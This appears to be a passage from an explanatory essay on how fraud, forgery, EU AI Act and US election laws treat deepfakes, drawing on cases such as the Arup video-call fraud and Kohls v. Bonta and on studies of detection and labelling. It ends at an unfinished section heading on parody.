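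These federal results are weaker precedents than they look. Kramer did not answer the FCC's formal notice or appear in the civil case, so the court in that case took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. It also assumed, without deciding, that private plaintiffs can sue under the voter intimidation provision. The League of Women Voters, which brought the suit, still called the ruling a critical precedent. Only the state trial tested the evidence against a defence, and it ended in acquittal. Kramer has refused to pay the fine, and according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*, he will not pay the voters either.

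### The Hong Kong video call

The victim of the January 2024 fraud in Hong Kong was the British engineering firm Arup. An employee in its finance department received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with synthetic versions of that officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

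Every element of fraud is present:

- **False representation of a material fact:** the people on the call were not Arup's executives, and the employee would not have paid strangers.
- **Knowledge and intent to deceive:** nobody assembles a meeting of synthetic colleagues by mistake.
- **Reliance:** the call overcame the employee's doubts, and the transfers followed.
- **Loss:** Arup's money left its accounts.

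English forgery law would probably cover the video too. Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance, so it was a stored recording, and it purported to come from people who had not made it. The intended prejudice was a loss of property. None of this depends on AI, and a mimic who obtained the same transfers by telephone would be guilty of the same fraud.

Hong Kong's fraud offence carries up to 14 years in prison. The US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges must consult but need not follow, grade offences in more detail, assigning each a level and raising it according to the circumstances. For fraud, the largest increase usually depends on the size of the loss, as set out in a table. The US Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the table's thresholds for inflation, effective 1 November 2026 unless Congress blocked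 the change. If an American court sentenced one of the organisers for wire fraud, the main steps would be as follows.

| Step | Old table | New table |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level for wire fraud | 7 | 7 |
| Increase for a loss of $25.6 million | 22 | 20 |
| Resulting level | 29 | 27 |
| Range for an offender with little or no criminal record | 87–108 months | 70–87 months |

The old table added 22 levels for losses above $25 million. This loss only just exceeded that threshold, so a small change in the exchange rate could have moved the sentence by more than a year. The new table adds 20 levels for any loss above $15 million and up to $35 million.

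On this scale, the money counts for ten times as much as the technique. Judges can add two levels if the fraud used sophisticated means or if a substantial part of it took place outside the United States. Elaborate deepfakes would probably count as sophisticated, but a scheme run from abroad would get the same two levels even if it used only an ordinary forged email.

### How well loss works as a scale

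Loss in dollars is easy to apply consistently, since two judges who accept the same bank records will reach the same line of the table. It also separates a $25 million theft from a $500 one without the court having to consider how convincing the video was. The fraud need not succeed, because the Guidelines use the greater of the actual loss and the loss the offender intended. If Arup's employee had hung up before sending anything, the organisers would still face the 20-level increase, provided prosecutors could prove how much they intended to steal.

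The amount lost is a less reliable guide to what a victim suffers. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice and takes a pensioner's last $9,000 gets no increase from the new loss table. The Guidelines do add two levels if the victim suffers substantial financial hardship, which brings the offense to level 9, with a range of 4 to 10 months. The US Sentencing Commission raised the table's thresholds on the grounds that inflation had reduced the harm and culpability that a given sum represents. In its *Public Data Briefing Video Transcript* (2026), the Commission estimated that the proposed adjustment would have lowered the offense level of 37% of the people sentenced under this guideline in fiscal year 2024.

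Ifrah Law's *White-Collar Sentencing Under the Amended Guidelines* reports that judges, practitioners and commentators have long thought the fraud guideline gives too much weight to loss and too little to culpability. Loss also leaves out harm to the people fraudsters impersonate. In the Arup case, it doesn't count the harm to the chief financial officer, whose colleagues may hesitate to trust him the next time he calls.

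### When nobody relies or pays

In January 2024 a recording circulated in which the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school's athletic director had made it with a voice-cloning tool. The district put the principal on leave, and he and his family received threats. In April 2025 the athletic director accepted a conviction, without admitting guilt, for disrupting school operations, and the judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

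The recording deceived many listeners, but its maker took no money from them. The loss table would add nothing for the damage to the principal's reputation or for his family's fear. The maker was finally convicted of an offence that protects the running of a school, not the person whose voice the recording imitated. English forgery law might address the harm to the principal better if the maker was trying to get him fired, but the case would depend on his potential loss of salary.

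The guest who posted the swimming-pool video on the community page likewise committed neither fraud nor forgery, because the residents who believed it handed over no money and a change of opinion about a pool is not prejudice under the English Act. California's impersonation statute covers a purpose of harming someone, so it might apply, but only if posting a fake speech that someone else created counts as impersonating the councillor. If the guest had used the councillor's voice to collect $200 for a fictitious pool fund, he would clearly have committed fraud.

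An intimate deepfake that its maker openly describes as fake can fall outside the offences of forgery, impersonation and fraud. Congress called such images "digital forgeries" in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but the crime it created depends on the depicted person's lack of consent and does not require that a viewer be deceived.

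## Deception: when an audience counts as misled

Fraud law deals with deception aimed at money or property. Many newer rules on deepfakes leave money out and depend on whether an item would mislead an audience. Legislators who write such a rule have to settle four points:

1. **The viewer.** They can choose an ordinary adult, the least experienced person likely to see the item, or the people who actually saw it.
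2. **The mistake.** Viewers can wrongly believe that a recording is authentic, that its message is true, or both.
3. **The importance of the mistake.** A retouched sky misleads people about the weather, which rarely matters.
4. **The result.** The rule can require that the item fooled someone, or only that it could have.

### The European definition

The AI Act requires disclosure of what it calls "deep fakes". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, divide the Act's definition into four criteria. AI-generated or AI-altered media must meet all of them:

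1. **Resemblance:** the item is highly similar to its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. **Existence:** the subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed.
3. **Kind of subject:** the item shows a person, an object, a place, an event, or an animal or other living thing.
4. **False appearance:** the item would wrongly strike a person as authentic or truthful.

The Commission interprets "existing" broadly, because a plausible invention can deceive people as well as a copy of something real. A realistic video of an invented politician therefore meets the second criterion, but one of an elephant driving a car does not. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the word more narrowly. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that legal scholars disagreed about the definition's scope before the guidelines appeared.

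Under the fourth criterion, an audience counts as misled if it is mistaken about either an item's source or its facts. The councillor's synthetic phone message gave the correct opening hours, but she never spoke the words, so it falsely appears authentic.

The test is objective, so the intentions of the deployer (whoever uses the AI system professionally) are irrelevant. The deployer has to consider the whole item, including its message, its setting and what the audience expects. An item can meet the test even if nobody believed it and it caused no harm, but it must be misleading about more than a trivial detail. The definition usually excludes colour correction but covers an AI image that makes a product look better than it is.

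Under the Commission's approach, deployers of deep fakes must consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the item, including children, older people and people with little digital experience. An item can qualify as a deep fake even if it would mislead only those groups. The Commission rejects the standard of a hypothetical average person here, though it uses that standard for chatbots, which must tell people that they are talking to a machine. Deployers need not anticipate every later repost, so a company can judge a video in its staff newsletter by how its staff would understand it.

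The guidelines give examples of content that counts as a deep fake and content that doesn't, and the four criteria account for them. In one, a realistic synthetic avatar of a company's chief executive congratulates employees on the past year's results. The avatar closely resembles a real person, which satisfies the first three criteria. Even if the results are accurate and the chief executive approved every word, employees could wrongly think they were watching the chief executive speak, so the Commission counts the video as a deep fake.

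In another example, a television presenter walks through mountains discussing the retreat of glaciers while an AI-altered background shows the ice shrinking from its historical extent to its present one. The glaciers are real and the animation resembles them. But viewers of a science programme will understand the moving ice as an illustration, and the retreat it shows did happen. The video does not meet the fourth criterion, so it is not a deep fake.

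Under the Act, a professional deployer must disclose a deep fake with a notice that people can see or hear; a machine-readable provenance mark is not enough. The rule is lighter for evident satire. The swimming-pool video meets the Act's definition of a deep fake, but the guest who posted it owes no notice because he did not generate it and was not acting professionally.

### The American reasonable viewer

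Under several American statutes, including Hawaii's former election law, the test is whether a reasonable viewer or listener would be misled. This is a legal fiction, an ordinary person with normal attention and judgement who is neither an expert nor unusually gullible. A judge or jury decides what that person would have thought, without needing a survey.

Under California's 2019 election law, an altered recording counted as deceptive only if it would appear authentic to a reasonable person and give that person a fundamentally different impression from the original. The second condition excludes trivial edits, but it is awkward to apply to a wholly generated scene, which has no original.

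The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies the same reasonable-person test to intimate images. A "digital forgery" must be one that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish from an authentic image. A crude fake can therefore fall outside the crime, however much it humiliates the person shown.

| Point | EU AI Act | American reasonable-viewer laws |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | The foreseeable audience, including its more easily misled members | An ordinary person of normal judgement |
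| Mistake | That the item is authentic, or that it is truthful | Usually that the item is an authentic recording |
| Importance | Changes that barely affect perception do not count | Varies; California's 2019 law required a fundamentally different impression |
| Result | The item need only be capable of misleading | Usually the same |

The choice of viewer matters most for borderline items. Suppose one viewer in twenty, mostly older people, would take a clumsy fake for real. The fake could well count as a deep fake in Europe, while an American jury would probably find that a reasonable viewer would see through it. The difference is easier to defend because the European definition leads to a label, which is a small burden for an honest publisher, whereas American statutes have attached criminal penalties and lawsuits to their definitions.

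### How well people recognise synthetic media

How easily synthetic media misleads people is partly an empirical question, and recent experiments on video give fairly consistent figures. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips each. The clips showed everyday scenes, and half came from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 22% to 100%, so the average viewer does not represent the whole audience well.

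On average, participants predicted their own scores accurately but overestimated their rank relative to others by about 13 percentile points. Those whose confidence exceeded their accuracy were more likely to judge clips to be human-made and more willing to share them.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found a similar overall accuracy of 60% among 87 viewers who each judged 36 silent clips. The viewers recognised 79% of the clips animated from a still image but only 43% of those generated from text. The DF26 test showed the opposite pattern. Sarfraz and colleagues used Veo 3 for the text clips and LTX Video for the animated ones, so the gap may reflect the tools more than the techniques.

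*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports judgements on about 17,850 videos, each seen by three reviewers. The reviewers judged generated videos correctly 60.3% of the time and genuine ones 71.9% of the time. They could also answer "uncertain", which did not count as correct, so not every missed fake was mistaken for a real video. Still images can be harder. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult pictures, and 165 users classified 54% correctly.

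The figures for speech look worse but need careful reading. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 American listeners to mark every passage that sounded artificial in 20 recordings. They marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech, but their pooled marks classified all five fully synthetic recordings as partly synthetic. Some listeners had evidently noticed a problem but underestimated its extent. Sarfraz and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrington, Cooper and Farid on a different task, recognising a particular person's voice, in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time.

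Participants in these experiments knew to look or listen for fakes, which people scrolling through a feed rarely do. But the video researchers usually removed the sound, and viewers saw no caption or account name. We therefore cannot tell from the results how many people a particular post would mislead. A court could still reasonably find that an ordinary viewer would believe a good text-generated clip, since viewers in *Synthetic Realities* took 57% of such clips for real.

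### What a label changes

If a false belief about authenticity were the only harm, a clear label that viewers accepted would remove it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. In two, American participants watched a fictional official, apparently filmed in secret, admit to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some viewers saw a deepfake and others saw an actor's unedited recording of the same script.

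Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been flagged as a deepfake. In the second experiment only, others read a general reminder that deepfakes exist. The table gives the percentage of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General reminder | Specific warning |
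|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Official, unedited recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Influencer, unedited recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In a comparison group, for whom a slot machine drowned out the official's admission, only 10.4% gave that answer. On a guilt scale from −3 to +3, that group averaged −0.29, unwarned viewers of the deepfake averaged 2.14, and viewers given a specific warning averaged 0.62. The specific warning removed just over three-fifths of the video's effect.

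Some warned viewers may have disbelieved the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who accepted that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still relied on its content to conclude that the official was guilty. In the third, 15 of 30 did the same with the influencer.

These groups are small, and the fictional setting leaves another possible explanation, that participants assumed a confession in a made-up story was there because the character had done it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects from how they framed the task. Participants also had almost no other evidence to consider, whereas voters usually know something about a real politician.

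A larger study found a similar result with an accusation instead of a confession. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. A synthetic witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Viewers who were warned that the video was a deepfake and its content probably false still thought the politician guiltier than did people who had read only a description of the crash. In the second experiment, a narrator also described the witness as a convicted fraudster, but this and the warning together cut the video's effect by only about half.

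Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike gaps in a story. Once viewers discard the accusation, they no longer know who was driving, so they fall back on the only name they have heard. This may explain why a warning works better against some fakes than others, but the experiments did not test the explanation directly.

In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports another study in which fake videos reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected manipulation. Text may have a similar effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), written messages persuaded people about equally with and without an AI label. For *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency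 photograph or an AI image. Participants remembered poorly where the picture came from.

Labels also affect unlabelled items. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, surveyed 1,354 people about true and false news posts, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but they also made participants more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and more hesitant about true claims with labelled AI images.

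*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which covers two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labelling some images made unlabelled ones seem more authentic. But *It Works When It Works*, a study of political images, found only limited evidence of this effect, and its labels did not change whether people thought the images were truthful. If the effect is real, it matters for platforms, because Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most deepfakes on risky subjects carried no platform label.

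### Where the test breaks down

The label experiments show a problem with defining deception as a false belief about authenticity. A deepfake warning corrects viewers' beliefs about where a video came from but leaves them to work out whether the official took the bribe. If the test is only whether an item appears to be an authentic recording, a clearly labelled fake confession misleads nobody and gets the lowest grade. The European definition might still cover the video because it includes false appearances of truth, but the Act's remedy is a label, which the video already has.

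A single file can also have several audiences, as the swimming-pool video did. The Commission's focus on the audience a deployer can foresee is a fair way to decide who owed a label. But it doesn't grade the file permanently, so a platform would have to reconsider each repost with its new caption and viewers. Audiences can also differ in subtler ways. Spearing and colleagues found that British participants believed the accusation more when the synthetic witness had an Indian accent than a British one, possibly because they noticed flaws more easily in a familiar accent.

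Graders also disagree about what an audience would believe. Rijsbosch and colleagues applied the Commission's criteria using detailed shared rules, with pairs of researchers classifying the same posts independently. Their agreement on the main labels ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They still found the boundary highly subjective, particularly for videos that mixed real and synthetic scenes. Thousands of platform moderators with a few seconds per post would probably agree less.

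The deception test will become less useful for ranking as generators improve. Rijsbosch and colleagues expected that a social media post meeting the first three criteria would usually meet the fourth as well. For the inexperienced viewer they had in mind, whether an item misleads depends mostly on whether it looks real, so a realistic clip of a cat playing would pass the test along with a fake confession. A grader could separate the two by considering how much the false belief matters, but that requires a judgement about the subject, which software cannot make from realism alone.

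Viewers may also become more suspicious, which would have the opposite effect on the test. Participants in *Synthetic Realities* mistook about half of the genuine nature clips for AI. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, reminding viewers that deepfakes exist made them less convinced by the unedited confession. If ordinary people come to doubt every video without a known source, a court might decide that a reasonable viewer would not have believed a forged confession. An official caught on a genuine recording could use the same doubt to dismiss it as a fake.

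## Election deepfake laws in American courts

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as Mr Reagan, released a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then US vice president and a candidate for president, in which a computer-generated copy of her voice made foolish and damaging remarks. The word "parody" appeared in the post's title but not in the video. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom of California demanded a law against such videos. He signed one, AB 2839, on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

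AB 2839 relied mainly on deception. It covered sound or pictures intentionally created or altered with digital tools that would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record. Fakes of candidates or elected officials also had to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, while fakes of election officials, ballots or voting machines had to be reasonably likely to undermine public confidence in the result. The restrictions began 120 days before an election and could last until 60 days after it.

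In October 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California temporarily blocked the law in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, then joined the case. Judge John Mendez's final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), held the whole law unconstitutional.

### Measuring the law against older offences

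American governments can punish a few long-established kinds of false speech, such as fraud and defamation (a false statement that damages someone's reputation). California argued that AB 2839 resembled the laws against such speech, but Judge Mendez found it broader than each one he compared it with.

Defamation law compensates people for harm that has happened, whereas AB 2839 covered content that was only likely to cause harm. The statute protected a candidate's electoral prospects as well as her reputation. A fake video in which a candidate promises to raise the retirement age could cost her votes without suggesting that she had done anything disgraceful.

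AB 2839, unlike common-law fraud, also did not require reliance and injury. California replied that lies meant to deceive voters and change how they vote cause real harm. Judge Mendez answered that intent to deceive is not enough, because *Alvarez*, the Supreme Court's case on false claims about military medals, protects even some deliberate lies.

California had a reasonable argument that AB 2839 could require only likely harm, because Justice Breyer's opinion in *Alvarez* accepted some laws that do the same. But he had identifiable victims in mind, and a candidate's lost votes are hard to trace to one video. He also warned that prosecutors might choose targets unfairly if they could punish political lies.

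The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that supported the state, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and exploiting another person's likeness. It pointed out that governments may punish both, but conceded that AB 2839 went further than those laws.

Judge Mendez thought the most important difference between AB 2839 and defamation law was who could sue. Normally only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation. Under AB 2839, the government or anyone who received the content could ask a court to stop it. Recipients could also claim damages and legal fees, even from someone who had only reposted it. This follows from treating deception as the wrong, since it is the audience that is deceived. But a popular video could produce thousands of potential plaintiffs, including the target's political allies.

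The harm clause also covered only fakes that hurt a candidate, not fakes that helped one. A campaign could have faked a video of its own candidate rescuing a child without violating it. Judge Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which American courts treat as an especially serious defect in a speech law. California asked him to weigh the law's lawful uses against its unlawful ones, a comparison the Supreme Court had told lower courts to make in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case on social media laws. He held that the comparison could not save AB 2839, because a viewpoint bias written into a law affects every use of it.

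### Strict scrutiny

Both sides agreed that AB 2839 had to survive at least strict scrutiny, under which the state bears the burden of proof.

California showed that it had a compelling interest. Judge Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections, citing the state's evidence about the fake Biden robocalls and research suggesting that deepfakes can confuse voters or keep them from voting. But he found that the law was not the least restrictive means, because the state had other tools:

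- **Existing law:** people could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.
- **Counter-speech:** the state, candidates and fact-checkers could publish corrections.
- **Education:** the state could fund campaigns to teach voters about AI.

The state's expert argued that deepfakes stick in the memory and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to posts, and to Grok, X's chatbot. Judge Mendez held that the state had not shown, as the test requires, that these alternatives would fail.

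Later experiments partly support the state's expert. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, warnings removed only part of the effect of a fake confession video, even though people read them first. A correction posted afterwards might well do less. But the finding weakens the case for AB 2839, which allowed some deceptive media if it carried a disclaimer.

Existing law deals with election deepfakes less completely than the ruling suggests. A defamation suit can take years, and a fake released on the weekend before an election can do its damage in two days. A jury acquitted Steve Kramer of all charges over the Biden robocalls, including voter suppression, two months before Judge Mendez ruled. But the state had to prove that remedies like these were inadequate, and one acquittal on unusual facts would not have been enough.

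David Loy, a civil liberties lawyer at the First Amendment Coalition, argued for relying on existing law before the court did. He told the Associated Press (2024) that defamation law already had established standards for proving a claim, and that the government could not create new categories of speech outside the First Amendment.

### The compulsory disclaimer

AB 2839 allowed parody and satire only if the maker added a notice that the media had been manipulated. The state argued that the law did not restrict Kohls, because parody does not claim to be an authentic record. Judge Mendez disagreed because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' jokes for real recordings. The state had earlier told the judge that a voter could have believed the Harris video.

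California compared the notice to the rule that campaign advertisements must name their sponsors, which courts review less strictly. Judge Mendez applied strict scrutiny instead, because the notice forced humorists to add words to a creative work. He concluded that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The law also required text so large that in many cases it would have filled the whole screen.

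The state offered to drop the size requirement. Judge Mendez rejected this too, because the remaining rule would have required labels on satire and parody but not on more harmful fakes. His objection left open whether a rule like the one in Hawaii's law, which required labels on all deceptive media, humorous or not, would do better.

### Hawaii's broader law

Hawaii's Act 191 avoided several features that Judge Mendez had criticised. It covered deceptive media that supported or opposed a candidate or ballot measure, so it applied to helpful fakes as well as damaging ones. Anyone could use its disclaimer, and not every viewer could sue. It also applied only to distributors who were reckless about the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people voted.

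The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident with about 7,500 Facebook followers, challenged Hawaii's election deepfake law. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled" and of President Trump endorsing Green for re-election, and she refused to add a disclaimer. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii barred state officials from enforcing the law against anyone (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

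Judge Shanlyn Park did not find Act 191 one-sided on its face, though she expected it to be one-sided in practice, because no candidate would sue over a fake that won them votes. She still applied strict scrutiny because the law restricted speech about particular subjects and exempted some speakers, such as broadcasters.

Under American defamation law, a politician must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Act 191 also had a recklessness requirement, but it concerned whether the distributor had disregarded the risk of affecting an election. Judge Park held that this standard made the law unconstitutionally vague because it forced speakers to guess at the effect of their posts and let officials apply their own political judgement. Most political speech is meant to persuade voters, so nearly anyone who posts about a candidate accepts a risk of changing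 someone's vote.

The law's breadth also counted against it. At the hearing, the state's lawyer conceded that Act 191 could apply to a direct message that only one person saw. Judge Park held that the disclaimer impermissibly altered the speaker's message, even though the requirement was not limited to parody. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text.

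Hawaii called the alternatives to Act 191 "far less effective", but its evidence was thin. Its own expert agreed that people with better media literacy are more likely to recognise political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching them would cost more than a ban. The state also conceded that much of what the act restricted would already count as defamation, and offered no evidence that defamation law was inadequate. It already banned knowingly false information about when, where and how to vote. A state with better evidence might do better on this part of the test, but it would still have to fix the vague standard.

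The ruling is less convincing on O'Brien's image of the Trump endorsement. A viewer scrolling past the sign reading "Free speech is cancelled" could easily see that it is a joke. But politicians often endorse one another, so some voters might believe an unlabelled picture of a president endorsing a governor. Judge Park treated both images as protected speech without asking whether the endorsement image was more likely to mislead.

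### Montana's intent requirement

According to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), Montana's 2025 law applied to AI-generated advertisements only if they falsely depicted a candidate or party and were intended to injure their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. Campaigns could not run these advertisements within 60 days of an election without a disclaimer. The law exempted satire and parody but did not define them.

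Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, ran advertising for a political committee called Accountability in State Government. The committee sent out leaflets with altered photographs of candidates holding pride flags and wearing large pronoun badges. Another leaflet showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, to criticise a vote for a higher fuel tax. Three candidates complained to the state's election regulator, Chris Gallus, whose office opened an investigation.

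The complaints show how hard the deception test can be to apply. In KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026), Janet Ellis, a Democratic state senator, said the makers had started with real images of the candidates. To the people in the photographs, the additions may have looked like false evidence about their conduct. Gallus decided that the leaflets used "humorous or outlandish images" and were satire. He announced this the day before an August court hearing, about four months after the first complaint, according to *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, a law firm that represents Bartel and Kohls.

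The state argued that its law was clear because reasonable people could recognise a deepfake in the vast majority of cases. Bartel's lawyers replied in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Monforton and Schulman, 2026) that, if so, corrections would work well and a ban was unnecessary. Both sides were too optimistic, since viewers in recent experiments classified only about 60% of video clips correctly.

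The state also compared its disclaimer to sponsorship notices, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*, its 2010 decision on campaign spending. The lawyers argued that a sponsorship notice helps voters trace who paid for an advertisement, whereas Montana's notice comments on its message. If Bartel's advertisement told voters that a senator voted to raise the fuel tax, it would also have had to tell them that it depicted conduct that falsely appeared authentic or truthful. The survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues supports his concern, because AI labels made participants more hesitant about true claims.

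On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters issued a preliminary order blocking the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and the committee, though it can still enforce the law against others. She found the law content-based, viewpoint-based and too broad for its aim, according to *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, which tracks lawsuits against state AI laws. Gallus's promise to dismiss the complaints did not end the case. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that Watters considered the plaintiffs' fear of enforcement legitimate because of the complaints and Gallus's own actions during the primary.

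### Minnesota and the pending cases

Minnesota's election deepfake law, passed in 2023, remains in force. According to the text quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), it applies within 90 days of an election and is the only one of these four laws that depends on the depicted person's lack of consent. It covers distributors who know, or reasonably should know, that the item is a deepfake and who intend to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election.

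Kohls also challenged this law, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reposted his Harris video. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to block the law without deciding whether it was constitutional. Colloton (2026), writing for the court in *Kohls v. Ellison*, held that Kohls could not sue because he labelled his videos as parody, so the law did not cover them. Franson could sue, but she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, which suggested the matter was not urgent.

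Kohls's lawyers objected that the word "parody" appeared only in the title. In their request for a rehearing, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argued that the law depends on how realistic the video is and has no exception for accompanying text. That is a fair reading, but the court's approach better fits the way people watch videos online, where a title can prevent a false belief. Under that approach, the same file can be lawful on Kohls's page but potentially criminal when someone reposts it without the title. In California, by contrast, the state's lawyer declined to say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video.

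X, the social media company, is also challenging the Minnesota law. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains that a judge put X's constitutional claims on hold during Kohls's appeal. Another claim relied on a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the judge later rejected this claim for lack of standing, because X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes to influence an election. The intent requirement thus made the law harder to challenge.

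| Law | Deception | State of mind | Harm | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | A reasonable person would take it for an authentic record | Knowledge or recklessness about falsity | Likely harm to a candidate, or to confidence in the result | Required on parody and on candidates' fakes of themselves | Struck down August 2025; order protects the plaintiffs only |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | A reasonable viewer would believe the person said or did it | Recklessness, including about the effect on the election | A risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Any item is lawful with a disclaimer | Struck down January 2026 |
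| Montana, 2025 law | It falsely appears authentic or truthful | Intent to injure reputation or deceive a voter | None need occur | Required, except on satire and parody | Blocked for the plaintiffs, September 2026 |
| Minnesota, 2023 law | It is realistic enough to pass as genuine | Knew or should have known it was fake, and intended to affect the election or injure a candidate | None need occur | A parody title took Kohls's posts outside the law | In force; constitutionality undecided |

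California's appeal in the AB 2839 case is before the Ninth Circuit (No. 25-6138), whose ruling would bind federal trial judges in California, Hawaii and Montana. When Monforton and Schulman filed their brief in August 2026, only the California and Hawaii trial courts had ruled on whether election deepfake laws are constitutional. A suit against New Mexico's law is also pending.

Judge Mendez also struck down a companion California law, AB 2655, in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The law would have made large platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to elections.

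### What a narrower law would reach

Judge Mendez suggested three ways to narrow AB 2839. The legislature could punish false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could ban provably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Or it could let only candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech sue, as in defamation law. Each version would require more than deception, such as an actual injury, a checkable fact about voting or a specific victim. He did not rule on any of them, so they only suggest what might survive.

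These models would cover some of the harms that legislators fear much better than others:

- **A cloned election official announces the wrong polling date.** A ban on false voting information would cover this clearly. Judges could check the statement without assessing anyone's political opinions, and Hawaii and other states already have such laws.
- **A cloned president tells voters to "save" their vote.** The Biden robocalls are harder to classify. They implied, falsely, that voting in the primary would cost people their vote in November. But Kramer's acquittal shows that proving voter suppression can be difficult.
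- **A fake recording shows a candidate taking a bribe.** Defamation law covers this if the maker knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. But courts rarely order a speaker to remove allegedly defamatory material before judgment, so the candidate might win damages long after losing the election.
- **A fake recording shows a candidate announcing an unpopular policy.** Voters may be badly misled, but supporting a tax or closing a swimming pool is not disgraceful, so defamation law may not apply. Nor is it a lie about voting procedure.

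The guest who posted the swimming-pool video would probably not fall under any of the three versions. Although some residents might vote against the councillor because of it, the video gives no false information about how to vote, threatens nobody and may not damage her reputation in the legal sense. The Montana order suggests that a different motive would not change this result, since an intent to deceive voters does not make up for a definition that covers too much political speech.

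A narrower law would therefore mostly repeat offences and claims that already exist. Its main practical benefit could be speed, for example if courts heard claims over false voting information within days. States could also respond with their own speech, by publishing the correct polling date or reporting that a recording is fake.

Platforms have more freedom than states because the First Amendment limits governments, not private companies. The town's community page could remove the swimming-pool video or label it as synthetic solely because it is deceptive. Under the California and Hawaii rulings, a state could not require the guest to add that label himself.

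## Parody and satire as a defence

Christopher Kohls called his fake Kamala Harris advertisement a parody, and a judge in California held that the state could not make him label it. The parody argument also comes up in disputes over reputation, copyright and impersonation, and in the EU's labelling rules.

A speawho claims parody has a different burden under each law. In an American defamation case, the person suing has to prove a false statement of fact, so parody is a reason the claim fails. In American copyright law, the parodist has the burden of proof. In a criminal impersonation case, the prosecutor has to prove harmful intent, and a defendant who says he was joking is disputing that intent. Under the AI Act, a professional who publishes a deepfake has to judge whether it qualifies as satire.

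### What a reasonable reader takes as fact

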